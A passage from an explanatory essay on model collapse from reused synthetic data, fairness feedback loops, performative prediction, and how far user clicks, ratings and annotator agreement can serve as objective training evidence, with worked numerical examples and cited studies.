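*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) sets a higher standard, counting it as collapse if a model does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. In the linear example, ten times as much natural data would reduce the error to about 0.1c, while ten generations of accumulated data leave it at 1.55c. The error stays bounded, but the nine rounds of synthetic data have made the model slightly worse.

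This helps explain why other researchers sound more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That result is about a failure to improve, so it is compatible with a bounded error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over many possible training histories are of limited use, because a company goes through only one, and variety may be lost in that one.

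### What happens to minority groups

If models lose rare cases first, people who appear rarely in the data are at greater risk of being lost. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) tested this with chains of image generators and classifiers. Each generator learned from its predecessor's images, and each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. With a dataset of celebrity faces grouped by gender, the minority group's share of the generated images fell to 0%. The images stopped being useful for training within five generations.

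The smaller group did not always disappear. One set of coloured digits collapsed into shapes like an 8, with little effect on the balance between groups. Images from a face dataset balanced by race and gender deteriorated badly but kept that balance. Developers therefore can't assume they know in advance which group will suffer.

A company could miss this damage if it tested each model against labels from the one before it. In the researchers' chains of 40 models that classified digits, accuracy on the original data fell by 10% to 15%. But each model agreed almost perfectly with the previous model's labels, so this test would have shown nearly 100% accuracy and almost no unfairness.

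Mixing in equal amounts of real data greatly slowed the decline. Wyllie and colleagues also filled each training batch with equal numbers from every combination of group and label, as far as the available images allowed. This usually made the classifiers fairer, but it failed on the face dataset when the generator produced too few usable faces from six of the seven racial groups. Selecting a small group's images more often can also expose those images to more labelling mistakes.

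In a newer study of language models, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had partly or wholly written. In one version, the model completed the openings of real biographies, so almost half of each round's text was still human-written. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. The gender gap in the table is a score based on how much more often the model recognized the right profession for one gender than for the other. General knowledge is the percentage of correct answers on a four-option multiple-choice test.

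| Round | Completed biographies: gender gap | Completed biographies: general knowledge | Whole biographies: gender gap | Whole biographies: general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

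Proskurina and colleagues see growing group bias as an early warning of model collapse. The first round supports this, since the gap between groups widened while general knowledge hardly changed. By the fifth round, the model that completed biographies had also lost ten points on the knowledge test. The model that wrote whole biographies ended with almost its original gap, but it did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. A small gap can therefore mean that a model has become bad at recognizing everyone's profession.

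Perplexity did not reveal the problem. It improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the version with completed biographies, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and a model predicts its own writing more easily. The study covers one dataset and one model with half a billion parameters, and the gap rose and fell between rounds, so its exact size at any one point means little.

### Detecting and correcting reused outputs

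Both misleading tests compared a model with its own or its predecessor's outputs. Developers can avoid this by using reference data, which are collected independently of the model's outputs. For a classifier, these could be images that people labelled without seeing any predictions. For a chatbot, they could be human answers to a fixed set of questions.

Developers can also give successive versions the same prompts and compare how often each word or group of people appears. A drift test on users' requests would miss a goblin problem, because the change is in the replies. Rare words require large samples. If a word appears once in 10,000 replies and its use then rises by 175%, 10,000 replies from each version would contain about one mention before the rise and three after, a difference that could easily be chance. A million replies from each would contain about 100 and 275.

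Such a comparison can find words that nobody thought to check, but it also produces false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one word in 1,000 will flag about 50 by mistake in a comparison of 50,000 words. OpenAI's next step, comparing the rewards for outputs to the same task with and without a flagged word, can show which of the remaining changes come from training. Developers can also easily miss a gradual change if they compare each version only with the previous one, so they should keep an old version as a fixed baseline.

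If developers record where data came from, they can later remove or limit the model outputs in it. A company can do this fairly easily for text that its own systems produce, but it is much harder for text from the web. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI developers share information about the origin of text, while Taori and Hashimoto point to watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's outputs, and to software that recognizes AI writing.

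Suppose half of a web collection is model-written, and a detector removes 80% of that half but also 5% of the human text. Of every 100 original documents, 10 model-written and 47.5 human-written ones remain, so the model-written share falls from 50% to about 17%. But if the wrongly removed documents come mostly from one group of writers, the filter also biases the collection against that group.

Knowing that a model wrote a text also doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. Developers reuse model outputs on purpose, and goblin references still ended up in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI could filter out creature words once it knew about them, but a crude filter would also have removed harmless text, such as most uses of "frog", which turned out to be legitimate.

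The best-supported remedy is to keep human data in the training set. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists both accumulating real data and keeping a sufficiently high proportion of it as remedies. The required proportion depends on the aim. A small share may prevent runaway errors but, by Taori and Hashimoto's formula, still allow a bias to grow considerably.

A bigger model alone may not help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse, and proposes training on outputs from a more varied set of models. This should help if the models have different tendencies, but much less if they all learned from the same model or reward.

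Human data also go out of date. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading AI companies already have large collections of text from before model outputs became common online, but those collections contain nothing about later events. Taori and Hashimoto also derive their limit by assuming that the pattern of human labels never changes. Companies therefore need new human data, and Shumailov and colleagues expect records of people's genuine interactions with AI systems to become more valuable. Those records also contain the models' replies, which people may paste or repeat in their next message, so a company would have to separate what users wrote themselves from what they copied.

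## Whether data collected from users can be objective

Even if a company can separate what users wrote themselves from what they copied from a model, it still has to decide how far to trust their words, clicks and ratings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes objectivity as freedom from influences such as particular perspectives, value judgements, community bias and personal interests. Data can be free of one of these influences but not the others. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Douglas (2004) distinguishes eight senses of the word, argues that none reduces to another, and treats each as a matter of degree. For user feedback, the most useful questions are whether the model influenced the data, whether observers agree on them, and whether they record a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

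### A model that is right about data it helped to create

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A traffic forecast, for example, can change which roads drivers take. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on outcomes that the model has influenced. They write D(θ) for the data that people produce while a model with settings θ is in use. Each retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average loss, a measure of error, on the latest data:

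next θ = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data from its own use returns the same model. No other parameters would fit that data better.

Suppose a video app predicts how many minutes a day a group of users will spend on cooking videos, and recommends more cooking videos when the prediction is higher. The average time they spend is 10 minutes plus half the prediction. The first model learns from pre-launch records, so it predicts 10, and the users then watch for 15 minutes. The retrained model predicts 15, and they watch for 17.5. The next predictions are 17.5, 18.75 and 19.4, and the predictions eventually settle at 20, where users also watch for 20 minutes.

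At that point the model's average error is zero, retraining does not change the model, and a drift test detects no drift because the data have stopped changing. Yet without the model's influence, the average would be 10 minutes. The records would look the same if these users had always wanted 20 minutes of cooking videos, so neither checking the model's accuracy nor collecting a larger sample would reveal the distortion.

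Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. For squared error in this example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds and each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 20. If users watched 1.2 more minutes for each extra minute predicted, the predictions would rise from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep growing.

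The hospital alarm violates the condition in a different way. A tiny rise in predicted risk, from just below 30% to just above, sets off the alarm and changes outcomes a lot, so no fixed ε limits the response. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between two models forever.

A model that retraining no longer changes can still perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on the data it produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms reaches this kind of stability, namely those that, in the long run, do about as well on average as the best fixed model in hindsight.

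A company that picks the model that is most accurate on its own data may pick one that influences people more. To put numbers on an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose that 60% of one type of user would buy a product without any prediction, and that every percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the true rate. A second type of user is the mirror image, starting at 40%. The stable model predicts 62.5% for the first type, and 62.5% of them buy. But a model that predicts 66.7% has a slightly lower squared error, although only 63.3% buy. Its exaggerated prediction moves the rate further from 50%, which makes purchases easier to predict.

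To find out what users would do without the model, the company has to vary the model's behavior, as in exploration traffic. If the video app acts on a prediction of 16 minutes instead of 20 for a random group, those users watch for 18 minutes. Lowering the prediction by four minutes reduced viewing by two, so a prediction of zero should give 10 minutes, assuming the relationship is linear down to zero. Viewing times from a random group whose recommendations did not use the model would be better evidence.

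To plan its server capacity, however, the company needs 20 rather than 10, because the recommendations will still be there next month. This is why Perdomo and colleagues consider it desirable for a model to be stable, meaning that its predictions match what happens when people act on them. The same data can therefore be a good guide to what users will do under the present system even if it is a poor guide to what they would choose on their own.

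### What agreement between observers shows

Douglas uses the term "concordant objectivity" for agreement between people who each report what they observe. Such agreement rules out individual quirks but not a "group illusion" or values that all the observers share. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it through their own judgement than when a fixed procedure leads them to it.

Agreement between different methods can also support a result, but only if the methods are independent. In Douglas's example, converting a thermometer's Celsius reading to Fahrenheit does not show that the thermometer works, because the two readings always agree. An infrared scan that gives a similar temperature is much better evidence that it works.

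Suppose five people check whether each of 10,000 customer messages asks for a refund, and each person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. All five will be wrong on only about three messages (0.2⁵ × 10,000). Now suppose a model suggests the answers, 1,000 of its suggestions are wrong, and each person accepts a wrong suggestion 80% of the time. All five will then agree on the wrong answer for about 328 messages (0.8⁵ × 1,000), and the dataset will show five matching votes for each, just as it would without the model's suggestions.

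The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues had a similar result. When raters worked without help, all five agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels. When raters saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the screen, all five agreed with it on 38%. Raters who saw the labels also felt more confident in their answers, although they failed checks of basic understanding about as often as the others.

A second model isn't necessarily an independent check. In the same study, GPT-4's labels matched those of Meta's Llama 3.1 fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.62. The two models scored only 0.47 and 0.44 when their labels were compared with the majority labels of unassisted raters. The models may have applied the categories in a similar way that differed from how people applied them.

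Independent observers can also share a mistaken assumption. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher Longino argues that justifying a claim involves exposing it to criticism from a variety of perspectives. A community needs recognized places for that criticism, a willingness to change in response, public standards, and some equality in whose views count. But assumptions that everyone in the community shares escape criticism, and may become more firmly established as a result. Longino therefore recommends openness to criticism from outside the community.

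User votes meet almost none of Longino's conditions. People who press a thumbs-up button don't explain their reasons, hear anyone else's, or learn whether the company changed anything. Millions of users can approve of flattering replies without anyone having to defend that judgment. The early doubts about OpenAI's flattering update came from expert testers, not from the users in its A/B test. A process in which raters discuss difficult cases and outsiders can inspect the guidelines would come closer to meeting the conditions. Even then, it would miss objections from people who stopped using the product because it served them badly.

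### Automatic records and what they are evidence of

A click log may seem more objective than any group of raters because a machine records it. Scientists in the late nineteenth century had similar hopes for photographs and self-recording instruments. In *The Image of Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (1992) call this ideal "mechanical objectivity" and give its motto as "Let nature speak for itself". The ideal came from scientists' distrust of their own judgement. Earlier makers of scientific atlases (illustrated reference works on subjects such as plants or organs) had been proud of their skill in choosing typical examples. Their successors wanted to avoid interpretation but still had to decide which objects to show and from which viewpoint.

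A click log can record without error that someone clicked the third result at 10:42, but an engineer decided to record clicks rather than, say, how long the person spent reading. Douglas argues more generally that fixed procedures eliminate individual judgement, but that the choice of inputs and thresholds builds in values.

It is also unclear what the click is evidence of. In *What Counts as Scientific Data?*, Leonelli (2015) argues that an object counts as data only if someone treats it as potential evidence for a claim and people can pass it on to others. A company could use the same click as evidence of server load or of the third result's relevance. The click is good evidence of server load, but poor evidence of relevance unless the company corrects for the result's position.

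On this view, some interpretations are still better than others. *What distinguishes data from models?* explains that data can represent the world, and that people have to treat them as representing something before using them as evidence for a specific claim. How well feedback can represent the world depends largely on the question being asked.

| Question | Is there a fact apart from people's opinions? | What records from users can contribute |
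|---|---|---|
| Did the borrower repay? | Yes | Outcomes for accepted applicants |
| Did the patient deteriorate? | Mostly, once the hospital has defined deterioration | Outcomes that treatment may have changed |
| Does the code work? | Mostly, if the requirements are clear | Faults that users notice |
| Was this result useful to the searcher? | There is a fact about the searcher's own needs | A careful rating, or a click as a weaker sign |
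| Is this post offensive? | No single fact | Opinions, which depend on who responds |

Even deciding whether a patient has deteriorated involves some judgement. If a hospital counts a transfer to intensive care as deterioration, its records depend partly on when staff decide to transfer patients. But doctors can check a disputed case against the patient's pulse and breathing, whereas no such measurement can settle whether a post is offensive.

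A platform can replace the question of whether a post is offensive with a factual one, such as what share of the people it targets would call it offensive. A random sample of those people would help answer that correctly. But the platform still has to decide whose opinion should count, a choice that jury learning leaves to the operator.

### Contaminated or correctable

One response to these problems is that developers should not use user feedback to learn what people want, because it is contaminated. The video app supports this view, because its records fit two very different explanations. Correcting the bias also requires information that the feedback doesn't contain, such as how likely users were to see a result, or what would have happened to a patient without an alarm. If a company didn't vary anything when it collected the data, it can't recover that information later through better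 analysis of its logs.

Chat feedback is also scarce. *WildReward* used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found that about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

The best argument that user data can be objective is that the company causes much of the contamination itself, so it is in a good position to measure it. It knows what it showed users and can change some of it at random. Joachims and colleagues randomly swapped results on a search engine for scientific articles to estimate how likely users were to look at each position. Live users then preferred the ranking that corrected for this. *WildReward* also describes chats as valuable, as long as the company filters them carefully.

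If bias in user feedback can be corrected, the correction comes from random variation in what the system shows users, not from the amount of feedback. Correcting for who saw what also doesn't make approval a measure of accuracy. The case for treating feedback as contaminated is strongest where a company can't vary anything without serious harm, as with alarms that save lives. It is much weaker for search results and videos, where a little randomness does users almost no harm.

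### Users and experts as judges

There is strong evidence that searchers know things hired workers don't when judging search results. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing tests the people and models that label its results. Bing collected ratings from employees, contractors and members of the public who had just searched for something they needed. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. The researchers then measured how well other labellers predicted these preferences.

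| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowdworkers | Cost compared with typical crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| Best crowdworkers | +19% | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One-twentieth |

Hired workers can make systematic mistakes. For example, someone who searches for a bank's name may only want to reach its website, and workers who don't realize this will underrate the website. Baidu's experts may have made similar mistakes.

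However, the comparison treats the searcher as right by definition, so it could not have shown that a searcher was wrong. It also used careful ratings instead of clicks, from people who had seen the page that Bing chose to show them. Searchers are still needed with GPT-4, because the researchers used searchers' ratings to choose its instructions. In a separate test on an older collection, rewording the instructions changed GPT-4's agreement with human assessors from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.72.

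Chatbot users also have needs that experts might not think of. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* found that real conversations covered a broader range of requests than two widely used datasets made with annotators. Most users preferred expert, detailed and serious replies, but many wanted the opposite. Conversations also vary with people's reasons for using a site. Liu and colleagues note that people visit Chatbot Arena to evaluate models, and that their conversations are shorter and contain more ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat, which are closer to everyday needs.

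Users are unreliable judges of whether an answer is correct. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes would pick an answer with a perfect accuracy score over an otherwise similar one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. About 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, though some of this may reflect errors in the accuracy scores, and the statistical model did not allow negative weights.

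By comparison, the average user would pick an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without 54% of the time. In log-odds, this is more than half the effect of the better accuracy score (0.16 against 0.28). If such effects add up, two features as attractive as a table could outweigh the difference in accuracy. But 42% of users preferred the answer without a table, and 46% disliked emoji. Experts can't call these preferences wrong, because the question is what users like.

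Two small studies suggest that people have trouble recognizing good advice on unfamiliar subjects. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians found clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) found no significant difference between users' ratings of answers that experts considered perfect and their ratings of the rest. The experts considered only 22 answers perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

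Users' ratings still have some value despite these studies' findings. For one chatbot in the medical study, laypeople found answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. Patients can't follow advice they don't understand, and physicians may not notice when advice is unclear to patients.

A company can therefore ask users about their needs and tastes, and ask experts about facts that users can't check. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) takes a similar approach to 90 emotional support replies. Lay raters judge which behaviours a reply contains and, separately, how helpful and desirable the reply is. The paper compares their judgements about behaviour with those of trained experts.

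### Disclosing and justifying the choices

Any company that collects data from users has to choose whom to ask, what to show them and what counts as a mistake. Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and that social values can enter science through those assumptions. If so, there is no neutral way to collect data, and researchers should disclose and justify their choices. Douglas adds that the values behind such choices remain when the choices are hidden, but other people can no longer examine them.

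Douglas argues that people may use their values to decide which errors are worse, but may not let their wishes replace evidence. A hospital may, for example, accept more false alarms to miss fewer patients in danger. A company would be letting its wishes replace evidence if it treated thumbs-up ratings as proof of accuracy because it wanted to release a model.

Disclosing a dataset's biases does not correct its labels, and a company could publish an honest description of a badly biased dataset and keep using it. Companies could also use disclosure as an excuse by saying that all data are biased anyway. Douglas's view that objectivity comes in degrees answers this excuse. Clicks from a ranking with random swaps are more objective evidence of relevance than clicks from a ranking that never changes. Longino's conditions require more than disclosure, since a community also has to respond to criticism.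 In her view, people may keep an assumption that lacks firm support, but they should be less confident in it.

Good documentation makes such criticism possible. For a dataset of user feedback, it should cover at least:

- which version of the model chose or wrote what users saw
- what the company varied at random, and with what probability
- how many people could have responded, and how many did
- how developers turned responses into labels, and which responses they discarded
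- whether raters saw a model's suggestions first

If the video app's records showed that every recommendation followed from a prediction of 20, a researcher would know not to treat 20 minutes as the users' independent preference. If the records also described the random group with a prediction of 16, the researcher could estimate the true figure of 10. Documentation can therefore allow a correction, but only if the company collected the right data.

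This information also has to stay with the data. Leonelli found in her work on biological databases that people process data several times to prepare them for others to use, and may change the data's format and shape.

The Baidu and Perspective cases show how much outside critics depend on access to data, code and documentation. Because Baidu's logs and the comparison code were available, Hager and colleagues could find the flaws in the original comparison and repeat it properly. Hartmann and colleagues could not trace Perspective's biases to their source, because Jigsaw had not documented its raters.

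In the Baidu case, however, the critics found the problems by examining the data and code, not by reading a description. Documentation can only cover problems its writers know about, so outsiders also need access to at least some of the data. That access is much harder to arrange for private chats and medical records than for search results.
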